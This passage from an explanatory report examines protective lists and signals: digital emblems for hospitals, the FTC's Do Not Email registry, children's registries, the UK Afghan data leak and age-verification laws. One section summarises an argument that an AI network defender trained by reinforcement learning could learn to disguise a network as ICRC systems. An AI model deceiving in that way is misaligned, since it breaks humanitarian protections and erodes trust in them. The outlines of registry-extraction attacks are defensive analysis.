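Lists can also fail when the recipient means to comply. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The organisation had given American forces the coordinates, but the crew had taken off early without loading the list of no-strike sites. In Gaza in April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, which had agreed its convoy's route with the Israeli military. The military's inquiry blamed failures to pass on the plan and said that the drone's camera could not pick out the logos on the vehicles at night.

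In March 2025 Israeli troops killed 15 medics and rescue workers near Rafah, in southern Gaza. The military first said the victims' vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals. It changed its account after a video from a dead medic's phone showed marked ambulances with their lights flashing. In Ukraine, some military medics have removed or covered the red crosses on their vehicles because they believe Russian forces aim at them. Their choice does not show whether unmarked ambulances are safer.

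### A red cross for computers

A painted cross doesn't help a military hacker identify a hospital, because the hacker sees only network addresses. Since 2020, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been working on a digital emblem, a machine-readable mark for the servers, devices and networks of hospitals and aid organisations. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems*, an ICRC report by Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a state that writes malware to disrupt its enemy's military supply software, then discovers that a hospital uses the same software. If the hospital's systems carry a digital emblem, the programmers can make the malware skip them.

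The ICRC put the idea to 44 experts from 16 countries. Most thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but some disagreed. The experts' most prominent concern was that the emblem would help attackers find medical systems. Criminals could use it to compile lists of "soft targets" or write malware that attacks every marked system at once. They could do so from anywhere in the world, whereas a gunman has to be near a hospital to attack it.

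Rodenhäuser and colleagues expect the extra danger from the emblem to depend on the attacker. Skilled hackers would learn little from it because they can already identify a hospital's network. In early 2022 the ICRC itself discovered that intruders had reached personal data on more than half a million people. Less skilled attackers would gain more from the emblem, as they would from any list of targets they couldn't have found themselves. The emblem could also put medical staff in physical danger where soldiers are bombing clinics or hunting them, since a mark on a doctor's phone could help to track its owner.

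The experts also worried that a military hacker who found no emblem on a system might conclude that it was a lawful target, even though the law protects unmarked hospitals and ordinary civilian computers too. That mistake would become more tempting as more hospitals adopted the emblem.

### How ADEM works

The ICRC's preferred design is the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich described in *ADEM* (2023). It replaces the painted cross with a signed statement that anyone can check. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the procedure, which for a hospital would run roughly as follows:

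1. The hospital creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one secret and one public. It ties the public key to its web address through a website certificate, which enters a public log that nobody can quietly alter. The hospital then can't deny having used the key.
2. An authority, such as a government or an aid organisation, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can limit the endorsement to certain network addresses or a maximum period.
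3. The hospital uses its secret key to sign an emblem, which lists the addresses of the protected systems and an expiry date.
4. The marked server sends the emblem and endorsements to anyone who tries to connect to it.
5. The attacking side checks the signatures, the dates and whether the emblem stays within the limits of the endorsements.

The ADEM check grades an emblem on a scale from unsigned to endorsed by an authority whose key the attacking side already trusts. No central body decides which authorities count, because under humanitarian law each party to a conflict authorises its own medical services. A military unit might trust keys from its own government or its allies, but a hospital on the other side will often be endorsed only by the unit's enemy. Such hospitals would benefit most from an endorser that both sides trust.

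The fourth step lets people check for an emblem covertly. Linker, Basin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* that hackers wouldn't ask for an emblem, because asking would warn the target of a possible attack. With ADEM, every visitor receives the emblem, so somebody checking it looks like any other visitor. IETF's *ADEM over UDP* (2024) requires a marked system to send the emblem at least once every five minutes to a visitor who keeps trying to connect.

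Encrypted transponders reply only to queries made with the right key. ADEM can't require a key, because its most important reader is an enemy who doesn't want to be identified. As a result, hostile readers can receive the emblem as easily as law-abiding ones. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. At 7,000 queries a second, the rate researchers reached against WhatsApp, one server could try them all in about a week and keep a list of every marked system that answered.

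ADEM therefore doesn't prevent a targeting inversion, and its designers leave the decision to the hospital. In *Digital Emblems*, a draft list of requirements for an internet standard, Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that an emblem can increase the risk of targeted attack. They require that hospitals and other issuers be able to remove an emblem when the risk outweighs the benefit, leaving no sign that the system ever had one. This is hard to guarantee because anyone who scanned the network earlier could have kept a copy. A smaller difficulty is that ADEM's public log, though it doesn't list the marked systems, may permanently show that an organisation registered an emblem key.

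Covert inspection also weakens the emblem as evidence. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish proof that an emblem was available at the time of an attack from stronger proof that the attacker received or checked it. They note that the stronger proof is impossible if the emblem can be checked undetectably. A prosecutor could show that a hospital's emblem was in place, but a hacker could still claim not to have seen it. Syrian relief groups wanted a record that removed this excuse, and a deconfliction list with signed acknowledgements can provide one.

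### Forged and borrowed emblems

An emblem that stops attacks also tempts people to fake it. The temptation grows as the protection becomes more automatic, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out for a proposed battlefield signal that would make weapons halt by themselves. On networks, Linker and colleagues suggest, a government might mark the equipment it uses to censor the internet, or a technology company might mark its whole infrastructure because a hospital rents part of it. They hope that signatures will make prosecution possible by tying each false claim to whoever made it.

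Signatures prevent forgery, but they don't prevent misuse of a real emblem. If the side that runs the hospital's network is dishonest, it can give a military computer the hospital's network address or route military traffic through the hospital's server, and the attacker will see a valid emblem either way. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes these attacks on ADEM and proposes an alternative in which the ICRC or a similar neutral organisation installs software in a sealed part of the device's processor.

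In this design, the attacking side first breaks into the computer and plants a small program, which opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the attacker's server. The sealed software adds a token to every such connection, and the attacker uses it to check whether the planted program is running on the same physical machine as the sealed software. A military computer falsely using the hospital's address fails this check. Operators can't tell that their computer is being checked, because the connection looks like any other. The prototype took about 144 milliseconds to produce a token for each connection.

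The scheme gives the attacker better evidence, but only after a break-in, so hospitals may reasonably dislike it as a safety check. It also depends on the sealed hardware keeping its keys secret, which Liskij and colleagues acknowledge it sometimes fails to do. The scheme isn't meant to hide the hospital, because they treat protected devices as the property of public institutions that don't need to conceal their identity.

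The law on false emblems assumes that a person decided to use one. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese argue that an AI system defending a military network might use one without being told to. Developers could train such a system by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when fewer attacks succeed and letting it find its own methods. It might learn from past data that attackers tend to spare ICRC systems. Network defenders already use decoys that imitate other organisations' computers, so the system could disguise the network as the ICRC's.

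Kwik and Wiese reason that this could happen but don't report a case in which it has. Their argument also depends on who is attacking, because the disguise earns a reward only if the attackers respect the emblem. Against criminals who prefer to attack hospitals, it would bring a penalty. A system trained against law-abiding opponents would therefore be the most likely to learn the disguise, and if it worked, those opponents would learn to stop trusting the emblem.

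They read the ban on misusing protective emblems as absolute, so it wouldn't matter that no human intended the deception. They suggest that developers use supervised training to stop defensive systems from imitating particular names, signs and addresses, though they expect this to be technically difficult. They also recommend signed emblems such as ADEM, which an AI system would be very unlikely to forge. A fake ICRC website would then fail the check, but a system that controlled a network containing a real hospital's server could still route traffic through that server.

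### Standardisation in 2026

The digital emblem is still a prototype. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC began what it calls the operational phase, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). The remaining work includes testing and standardising the emblem and deciding who may certify organisations as humanitarian. Kwik and Wiese mention an earlier test at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre.

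A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols, is responsible for technical standards. Its charter, on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page, requires three documents in strict order, on requirements, overall architecture and a protocol. The group planned to call for final comments on the requirements in November 2025 but was still revising them in July 2026. The requirements document was the only one it had adopted, and the IETF listed ADEM's specifications as related drafts that the group had not adopted.

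The charter may also change how covert the checks are. It starts with the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and Linker (2026) describes how to publish ADEM emblems there. ADEM's original design sends the emblem to every visitor, but a hacker has to look up a DNS record. Fainchtein and colleagues would accept some detectable checks if the checker has a large enough anonymity set, a group in which an observer can't tell who is asking. Whether DNS lookups meet that condition depends on how many other people request the same records and who can watch the requests.

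A finished standard would still have no legal force of its own. Rodenhäuser and colleagues write that states could add the emblem to humanitarian law either by adopting a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions or by revising an existing annex on signals, which they last amended in 1993. Each country would then have to write the rules into its own law and punish misuse.

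## Registries of people who ask for protection

Unlike a digital emblem, which works only if a possible attacker can see it, a registry can stay secret, because its keeper can answer questions about particular entries without publishing the whole list. Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, to plan a Do Not Email registry for people who didn't want unsolicited advertising, modelled on the popular Do Not Call list of telephone numbers. The FTC considered whether secrecy would be enough to protect it. Its report, *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), advised against building the registry, because spammers would probably use it as a directory of working addresses.

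### Three designs for a Do Not Email registry

The FTC asked technology companies for proposals. Ten of them proposed a registry, and their plans followed three basic designs.

The simplest design was a list of individual email addresses. Advertisers would have to delete the registered addresses from their mailing lists, which the industry calls scrubbing. They could do this with their own copy of the registry, as telemarketers do with the Do Not Call list, or they could send their mailing lists to the FTC, which would return them without the registered addresses.

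Another design listed only domains, the part of an address after the @ sign. An internet provider could register its domain to refuse spam on behalf of all its customers. Domains are already public, so listing them would expose nobody. But providers already banned unsolicited bulk email, and spammers ignored the bans. In December 2003, Britain began requiring advertisers to get individuals' consent, yet spam rose from 54.9% of British email that month to 60.1% in April 2004.

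In the last design, advertisers would give their messages and mailing lists to a forwarding service, which would deliver only to unregistered addresses. This would protect the registry well, because advertisers would never learn which addresses the service had skipped. But the FTC expected most spammers to disguise their advertisements as personal messages. If all email had to pass through the service, a single breakdown could also stop email across the country. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who advised the FTC, thought engineers could avoid that disruption, but he agreed that the service would do little against spammers who ignored it.

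### Why the Do Not Call list was different

Telemarketers gain little from a list of working telephone numbers. Many numbers are in public directories, and a machine can find the rest by dialling in sequence. Email addresses have no directory and come in almost unlimited combinations. A spammer can guess them, but most guesses bounce, and internet providers block senders whose messages bounce too often. A list of live addresses would help a spammer avoid being blocked.

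The FTC expected people to register 300 million email addresses at first, a list worth $3 million even at one cent per address. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained how email addresses differ from telephone numbers in an interview for the FTC's *Report to Congress Pursuant to CAN-SPAM Act* (2004). Email addresses are "born" private, she said, so a registry would encourage people to hand over something they could have kept to themselves. The share of listed parties that attackers couldn't otherwise find, f, is therefore close to zero for telephone numbers and much higher for email addresses.

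The two lists also differ in how easily authorities can catch people who misuse them. Telephone companies record which number to bill for each call, so investigators can usually trace a telemarketer. Most telemarketers are also ordinary businesses that want to obey the law. In a poll in early 2004, 92% of people who had joined the Do Not Call list said they were getting fewer calls.

Spammers were much harder to trace. One internet provider analysed 45 million spam messages from 2003 and linked only 2.6 million to anyone. It identified 271 senders but had enough evidence to sue or warn only 91, after about 12,100 hours of legal work. In *FTC Shoots Down Spam Registry, Boosts Authentication Scheme* (Callaghan, 2004), Meng Weng Wong, who developed a system for checking where email comes from, compared a Do Not Email list without accountability to a "do not break into my house list".

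The National Consumers League argued that heavy penalties would deter misuse, and that spammers would avoid people who had shown they didn't want advertising. But the FTC thought penalties would achieve little as long as spammers could hide their identities.

The FTC therefore wanted email systems to authenticate senders first, by checking that a message comes from the domain it names. It planned a summit that autumn to encourage a common standard, and considered making one compulsory if the industry couldn't agree. It would reconsider a registry only if spam remained a serious problem and new technology had removed the risks. Authentication makes senders identify themselves, so the people who need protection don't have to join a list. But it confirms only the domain, so investigators still have to find out who was using it.

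### How a filtering service reveals its list

Keeping the registry on the FTC's own computers would not have stopped spammers from extracting addresses. Suppose a spammer submits 1,000,000 guessed addresses to have the registered ones removed, and gets back 950,000. The 50,000 missing addresses are all live and registered, which makes them more valuable to the spammer than the returned ones, which may not exist. By repeating this with new guesses, the spammer could eventually reconstruct much of the registry without breaking into any computer.

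The keeper can't easily spot this attack, because an honest advertiser might also buy a mailing list and submit it for scrubbing. The keeper also can't withhold the results, because honest advertisers need them to obey the law.

Some companies suggested storing the addresses as hashes. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the original. But the same text always produces the same hash, so anyone with a copy of the hashed registry can hash a guessed address and look for a match. Felten judged that publishing the hashed list would be about as secure as letting advertisers look up addresses in a central database.

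Hashing is especially weak when there are few possible entries. There are ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion a second can hash them all in ten seconds and recover every number in the file. Email addresses are more varied, but an attacker can start with common names and popular domains. The FTC's experts also saw little benefit in adding random characters, known as a salt, before hashing, because the keeper would have to store the salts with the hashes and a thief would get both. A different salt for every entry would make an attacker repeat the ten-second search for each one, but honest advertisers would also have to repeat their work.

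### Keys, limits, charges and test entries

A secret key is a better defence against theft. If the keeper mixes a key into every hash and stores the key separately, a thief who takes only the file can't test guesses, though an employee with access to both still can. The key doesn't stop the scrubbing attack, because the keeper has to use it whenever an advertiser submits a list. Jason Catlett of Junkbusters, an anti-spam company, pointed out that each advertiser could have a different key, which would help to trace a leaked copy. But an advertiser with its own key and copy could test as many guesses as it liked.

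Limits on queries slow the scrubbing attack, as they would have slowed the researchers who collected WhatsApp accounts, but they also slow honest advertisers, who may need to check millions of addresses. With a limit of 10,000 queries a day, a spammer would need 100 days to test a million guesses, while a company with ten million customers would need 1,000 days to check its list once. A spammer could also get around the limit by setting up several companies.

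Charging spammers to check addresses against a registry deters guessing only when few guesses succeed. At half a cent per address, a million guesses cost $5,000. If 50,000 of them match, the spammer pays 10 cents for each protected address. The FTC found that marketers were already paying 10 to 40 cents to use a verified address once, so this charge would not deter them. If only 500 guesses match, each protected address costs $10. But checking one particular child's address still costs half a cent.

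The keeper can also add secret test addresses to the registry. If one of them receives an email, somebody has probably stolen the registry. This detects only theft of the readable file, because a spammer who guesses addresses will almost never guess a random test address. By the time the email arrives, the thief also has everyone else's addresses, and the people on the list can protect themselves only by getting new ones.

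All of these measures make misuse slower, more expensive or easier to notice, but the registry's keeper still has to tell each advertiser whom to leave out. The forwarding service avoids this by withholding that information from the advertiser. Some cryptographic proofs avoid it by letting people show that they qualify without joining a central list.

### The children's registries in Utah and Michigan

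The FTC was most worried about lists of children's addresses. It had found no evidence that spammers were targeting children, partly because spammers usually couldn't tell which addresses belonged to children. A children's registry would identify those addresses, and the FTC called the possibility of paedophiles getting hold of it "truly chilling".

Utah and Michigan passed laws to create such registries anyway, and both registries were operating by early 2006. Parents could register a child's email address or other contact details, and companies advertising alcohol, tobacco, gambling or pornography had to remove those details from their mailing lists. Government Technology reported that Utah's attorney general, Mark Shurtleff, compared the registry to the chip that lets parents block television programmes.

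When Illinois considered a similar law, staff at the FTC (2005) warned a state legislator that the registry's employees could misuse it and that hackers could steal it. They also doubted that the state could check the background of every employee at every marketing firm that used the registry. The bill died in committee.

Unspam, the company that ran both registries, said it had dealt with the FTC's concerns. But Chief Marketer's *Unspam Says Kids' Addresses Are Safe; Contracts Indicate It Suspects Otherwise* quotes Unspam's contracts with the two states, which state that senders "may extrapolate valid information" about listed addresses by comparing their lists. The contracts also free Unspam from any duty to prevent this. Utah charged $5 and Michigan $7 for every thousand addresses checked. Unspam received $4 of each fee, so it earned more when senders checked more addresses, even guessed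 ones.

Few people had registered, with 3,984 entries in Michigan and reportedly fewer than 2,000 in Utah. This made large-scale guessing expensive. A million guesses in Michigan would have cost $7,000, or about $1.76 per entry even if they had included every entry.

Utah and Michigan still offer the service. The Utah Child Protection Registry assures parents that registered addresses are safe because senders never receive them. But the Utah Code's *Child Protection Registry* requires the state to warn everyone who registers that their contact details "may be at a greater risk" from marketers who break the law. Improperly taking details from the registry is a serious crime in Utah, but prosecutors have to detect it first. The Michigan Department of State tells companies in *Ensure Your Compliance with the Michigan Children's Protection Registry Act* that the addresses on their mailing lists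 never leave their own computers, and that scrubbing up to ten million entries usually takes less than an hour. This protects the companies' lists, but a company can still compare its list before and after scrubbing to see which addresses were removed.

Utah has made its list somewhat less useful to predators by also accepting the addresses of parents and whole schools. An address on the list may therefore belong to an adult, although it still suggests a child lives in the household. Neither the FTC's letter nor Chief Marketer's article describes anyone using either registry to find a child. That is only weak evidence of safety, since a person who learned an address this way would leave little trace.

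### The leak of Afghan applicants' data

A much more dangerous leak involved Afghans who had asked Britain for protection from the Taliban. In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government to help establish who was eligible for relocation. The spreadsheet seemed to list about 150 applicants to a scheme for Afghans whose work with Britain had put them at risk. It also contained hidden data on more than 18,500 applications, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary inquiry. The ministry learned of the leak only in August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted the details of ten people.

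The House of Commons Defence Committee called the leak a "foreseeable systemic failure" in its inquiry report, *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026). Official guidance had warned for years about hidden data in spreadsheets. The ministry had already exposed the email addresses of 245 applicants in a separate incident in September 2021.

In September 2023 the government obtained a super-injunction, a court order that bans people from revealing even that the order exists. It then set up a secret relocation scheme, the Afghan Response Route, for people in the spreadsheet who didn't qualify under the main scheme but seemed at highest risk. The plan grew from about 200 applicants and their families to about 3,000 applicants. By June 2025, 3,383 people had arrived through the secret scheme, according to EIN, an immigration information service. The ministry estimated the scheme's total cost at about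 £850 million, but the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, didn't have enough evidence to trust that figure.

The government revealed the leak on 15 July 2025, when the High Court lifted the order. It had already closed the main scheme to new applicants, and it now ended the secret one.

The spreadsheet listed about 18,800 applicants, and the ministry had found more than 15,700 of them ineligible. The leak therefore exposed thousands of people to possible targeting for seeking protection that Britain had refused them. Some refusals in the wider relocation programme were wrong, and a separate review overturned 884 decisions against former members of Afghan units that had worked closely with British special forces.

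### Rimmer's case that the leak added little risk

The government ended the secret scheme after a review by Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant with a background in intelligence. In *The Independent Policy Review*, Rimmer (2025) assessed how much the spreadsheet added to the danger applicants already faced. He concluded that being listed on it was unlikely to be enough to make the Taliban act against someone.

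Much of Rimmer's argument concerned what the Taliban already knew. When they took power in 2021, they inherited the former government's payroll, medical and biometric records. One pay system held about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields, including family connections. Neighbours would often know who had worked with foreign forces. Some entries in the spreadsheet barely identified anyone. Rimmer also thought the Taliban were now more interested in people who threatened their rule than in those who had served the old government. He found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the spreadsheet.

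Rimmer was in effect arguing that f was low, not that being found was harmless. He cited Human Rights Watch's evidence that the Taliban had taken over employment records once used as a payroll and, in 2021, used them to find former security personnel to arrest and execute. He also reported that Rawadari, an Afghan human rights group, had documented 91 killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2024, up from 83 the year before.

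Rimmer's evidence was often anecdotal, and he accepted that the leak might put some people at higher risk, for example by confirming a suspected link to foreign forces. He also suggested that the government might have made the spreadsheet look more valuable by creating a special scheme and getting such an unusual court order.

The High Court (2025) summarised the review as finding that the Taliban "likely already possess the key information in the dataset". This is somewhat firmer than Rimmer's own statement that nobody could say for certain how useful the spreadsheet would be to them. A small increase in each person's risk can also lead to many deaths in a large group. If the leak added a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed for each of 10,000 people, about ten would die.

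### What applicants reported afterwards

The charity Refugee Legal Support and researchers at two British universities surveyed 350 Afghans affected by the leak, of whom 231 said the ministry had told them it had exposed their data. Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* reports that 49 of the 231 said relatives or colleagues had been killed because of the leak. According to Forces News, 200 of them described threats to themselves or their families, ranging from house searches to extreme violence. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), a former interpreter said the Taliban had carried out a search after the leak. He also said that his brother had been killed and that the Taliban had shot his wife.

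These accounts make it hard to believe that Britain's former allies are now fairly safe, but they don't show whether the spreadsheet caused the attacks. The people who had suffered most may have been the most likely to answer the survey. Victims also can't usually know whether the Taliban found them through the leak, an old payroll or a neighbour. All 200 could have faced real threats even if the leak had not increased the danger.

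Rimmer's evidence had the opposite weakness. He worked while the leak was still secret, so most of the people affected didn't know about it and couldn't have connected it with anything that happened to them. He also finished before the public announcement, which he had expected to increase the Taliban's interest in the spreadsheet, so his findings are little evidence of what happened after July 2025.

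The Defence Committee considered Rimmer's review coherent and independent, but concluded that it should not be treated as the final assessment of risk. Only one of Rimmer's sources had described a materially different threat, while the committee heard from a wider range of people who said that attacks on Britain's former allies were continuing or increasing. Researchers could learn more by comparing applicants in the spreadsheet with similar people who applied after February 2022 and so were not in it.

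When the government finally told people about the leak, it didn't say which of their details were in the spreadsheet, so they couldn't tell whether they needed to change their phone number, warn their relatives or help them move. Only 38% of the 231 survey respondents found the security advice helpful.

In June 2026 about 7,000 people whom Britain had accepted were still waiting to move there, including about 3,700 believed to be in Afghanistan. Under a policy ministers announced that April, they must normally reach another country on their own within twelve months. The committee warned that this deadline could exclude eligible people who are too poor or vulnerable to make the journey.

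## Age checks and the signals they send

The children's registries in Utah and Michigan hold only the contact details that people choose to enter. An age check has to cover everyone who uses a service, because a website can't identify the children without also checking the adults. Britain, Australia and many American states now require age checks for pornography, social media or app downloads. Companies use four main methods.

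### Four ways to check an age

In the most familiar method, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie, which software compares with the picture on the document. The checker needs only the date of birth but also receives a name, a document number and often a home address. Newer designs, including the European Union's age app, aim to confirm that someone is over 18 without passing on those other details.

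Face estimation doesn't require an identity document. Software trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates the user's age from a selfie or short video. The software doesn't need a name, and the company can delete the image immediately, although users have to trust that it does.

A service can also infer a user's age from data it already records, such as how long the account has existed, when the user is online and what they watch or type. The user doesn't have to do anything and may not know that the service is estimating their age.

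In the newest method, somebody enters a birth date or proves an age once, on a phone or in an app store account. The phone or store then sends apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15.

| Method | What goes in | What the checker may store | Who learns the result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Photo of the document, often a selfie | The images, especially during an appeal | The checking company and the website | Over 18 |
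| Face estimation | Selfie or short video | The estimate, and the image unless deleted | The checking company and the website | Usually over 18, sometimes an age group |
| Behaviour | Account history and activity | The activity record and an age label | The service itself | Probably under 18 |
| Device or app-store signal | A declared or verified age | The age, and a bracket for each user | Every app that requests it | A bracket for adults and children alike |

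A check that proves someone is over 18 mainly exposes adults, who have to hand over a document or a picture of their face. Children provide no proof, so the website can't distinguish them from adults who refused. A label that means "under 18" identifies children to everyone who receives it.

Children become easier to identify as more adults prove their age. Suppose a website has 900 adult users and 100 child users. If half the adults prove their age, the users who haven't are 450 adults and 100 children, so 18% of them are children. If 90% of the adults prove their age, only 90 adults remain in that group, and more than half of the group are children.

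### Errors near the age limit

Face estimates are imprecise, so services that have to exclude under-18s often set the pass mark higher, at 21 or 25. Suppose the software's errors follow a normal distribution centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the pass mark is 21. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then:

share of 19-year-olds refused = Φ((21 − 19) / 3) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 75%

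share of 16-year-olds who pass = 1 − Φ((21 − 16) / 3) = 1 − Φ(1.67) ≈ 5%

Lowering the pass mark to 18 would cut refusals among 19-year-olds to 37%, but 25% of 16-year-olds would then pass. Changing the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires more accurate software.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software on millions of official photographs. In its 2024 evaluation of six algorithms, the best average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. The standard deviation in the example corresponds to an average error of about 2.4 years, which assumes somewhat more accurate software than NIST found. But NIST's average covers people of many ages, and the error near 18 can differ. Visa photographs are also better lit than most selfies.

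NIST found that errors were almost always larger for female faces. They also varied with age, image quality and region of birth, which NIST used instead of skin tone. Even a small bias matters near the age limit. If the software underestimates the ages of one group by a year on average, it will refuse 84% of that group's 19-year-olds instead of 75%. If it overestimates by a year, about 9% of the group's 16-year-olds will pass instead of 5%, so the check protects those children less than others.

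Adults whom the software refuses usually have to show a document, and some don't have one. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that nearly 21 million American citizens of voting age had no current driving licence, and that about 2.6 million had no government photo identification at all. Australia's social media law forbids platforms to demand government identification unless they also offer another method.

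### The Discord breach

Appeals against wrong age-check results leave a service holding identity documents even if it normally avoids collecting them. Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, let users appeal if it had wrongly judged them too young. It asked them to photograph themselves holding an identity document and a piece of paper with their username. Each photo linked a legal name and a face to an account that might otherwise have been anonymous.

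In September 2025 an intruder got into the system that handled Discord's customer support, took users' data and demanded a ransom. Discord disclosed the breach on 3 October. Five days later it said the breach might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The intruder could also have taken names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The breach did not expose passwords or full card numbers.

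The attackers claimed to have over 2 million identity photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord told The Record that the attackers' numbers were wrong and part of the extortion attempt, and that it would not reward those responsible. The attackers told BleepingComputer that they had found roughly 521,000 support requests about age checks. Two million photos would mean almost four for each request, which seems high, but Discord's figure of 70,000 users would mean fewer than one user for every seven requests. The attackers had reason to exaggerate and Discord had reason to choose a low estimate, so the true number remains uncertain.

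Discord blamed the breach on 5CA, an outside customer support company, and said 5CA had used the photos to review age appeals. 5CA replied that it had not been hacked, its systems were not involved and it had handled no government IDs for Discord. It suggested "human error" might be the cause but gave no details, according to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*.

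Discord and 5CA may disagree partly because they meant different things by a breach. Discord wrote that it had cut off the vendor's access to "our ticketing system", and the attackers said they had used a support worker's account. If the attackers logged in to Discord's system that way, 5CA's own computers could have been untouched. But that wouldn't explain how 5CA could have handled no identity documents if its staff were reviewing them for Discord.

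Deleting the photos promptly would have limited the damage, but companies may have reasons to keep records. The Australian government's 2025 trial of age-check technology found that some providers were building tools to let regulators or police retrace how a person had proved their age, although nobody had required this. Records kept for this purpose could be stolen or gradually put to other uses.

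### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) avoids collecting documents. An adult setting up a device enters the birth date or age of its main user, and nobody checks the answer. The operating system then puts the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Each app has to request the bracket when the user downloads and launches it. Buffy Wicks, who wrote the bill, calls this a "privacy-first approach" in *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025).

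The description is fair compared with sending a passport to dozens of apps. The signal contains no name, and one entry on the phone replaces many separate checks. But it also gives every developer the user's age bracket, which many of them had no reason to ask for. A company that makes children's games already knows that most of its users are children. The developer of a torch or weather app usually doesn't know which of its users are children, and the signal would identify those under 13. Apps often collect a device's location or internet address too, so a dishonest developer could combine the age bracket with those.

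If a parent has entered a full birth date, an app that requests the signal every day will see the age bracket change on the child's 13th, 16th or 18th birthday. The developer then knows the child's exact date of birth.

The legislature amended the law in September 2026, and the text on CalMatters' bill tracker restricts several of these uses. Nobody may request a signal unless a law requires it. Operating systems must send the minimum information necessary, and developers may not ask for more or share the signal for purposes outside the law. These limits probably rule out daily requests made only to discover birthdays. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

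These penalties could be enormous for a company with millions of young users, so they should deter established firms. Like the penalties proposed for spammers, they would be less effective against a developer who publishes under a false name from abroad. But app stores have more information about their developers than email systems have about senders, so California has a better chance of enforcing its rules.

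The signal is only as accurate as the age someone enters. A parent can lie to give a child more freedom, and a child may use a parent's old phone. Developers must normally treat the signal as the main evidence of a user's age, but if their own information is clear and convincing, they must use that instead. Operating systems and app stores that act in good faith aren't liable for a wrong signal.

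The law also exempts distributors of operating systems that people may freely copy and modify, including most versions of Linux. In April 2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft with similar duties for browsers and websites, but the final text leaves out browsers and covers websites only where an app's developer runs them.

In November 2026, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Alajaji's *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (2026). By July 2027, owners of devices set up before the law takes effect must be given a way to enter an age.

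### Texas and Utah add parental consent

Texas's App Store Accountability Act uses the same four age brackets but requires app stores to verify each user's bracket by a "commercially reasonable" method, a term it doesn't define. Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains that a store must link each minor's account to an adult's and verify that the adult has legal authority over the child. The adult must then approve each download and purchase separately. Developers receive the user's age bracket and consent status.

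Verification makes the Texas signal harder to fake than California's, but it requires someone to hold the evidence, at least briefly. Evidence of a parent's authority may be more sensitive than a birth date. A teenager whose parents are absent, or whose guardian has no papers, could lose access to ordinary apps. The Texas law exempts some apps, including those that provide emergency services.

Texas allows developers to use the data only to enforce age limits, comply with the law and apply safety features or default settings. They must delete it after completing verification, which California's rules for developers don't require. But if an app gives children special settings, anyone who can see those settings on an account can guess that its owner is a child, even after the developer deletes the data.

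A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, before it took effect. The judge, quoted by Fox Rothschild (2025), compared it to making every bookstore check the age of every customer at the door. The Fifth Circuit appeals court disagreed and put the law into effect. Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026) reports the court's 4 June order, which found that Texas was likely to win.

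The two courts differed on how strong a justification Texas needed. The district judge treated the law as a restriction on speech based on its content, which must pass the strictest test. The Fifth Circuit saw it as a restriction on commercial speech, which needs only a "reasonable fit" between the law and child safety. The Supreme Court left the law in effect during the appeal (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). The Fifth Circuit had heard the case by early August, and Sellers (2026) wrote in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* that the outcome depended on how the law classifies app stores.

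Utah passed a similar law in 2025 but has postponed its main duties until 6 May 2027. According to *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*, a summary from the law firm Wiley Rein, amendments limit developers to roughly the same uses of age data as in Texas. The amendments also took enforcement away from the state's attorney general. Parents of a child harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but they would first have to discover that a developer had misused the signal.

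### Blocking children to avoid liability

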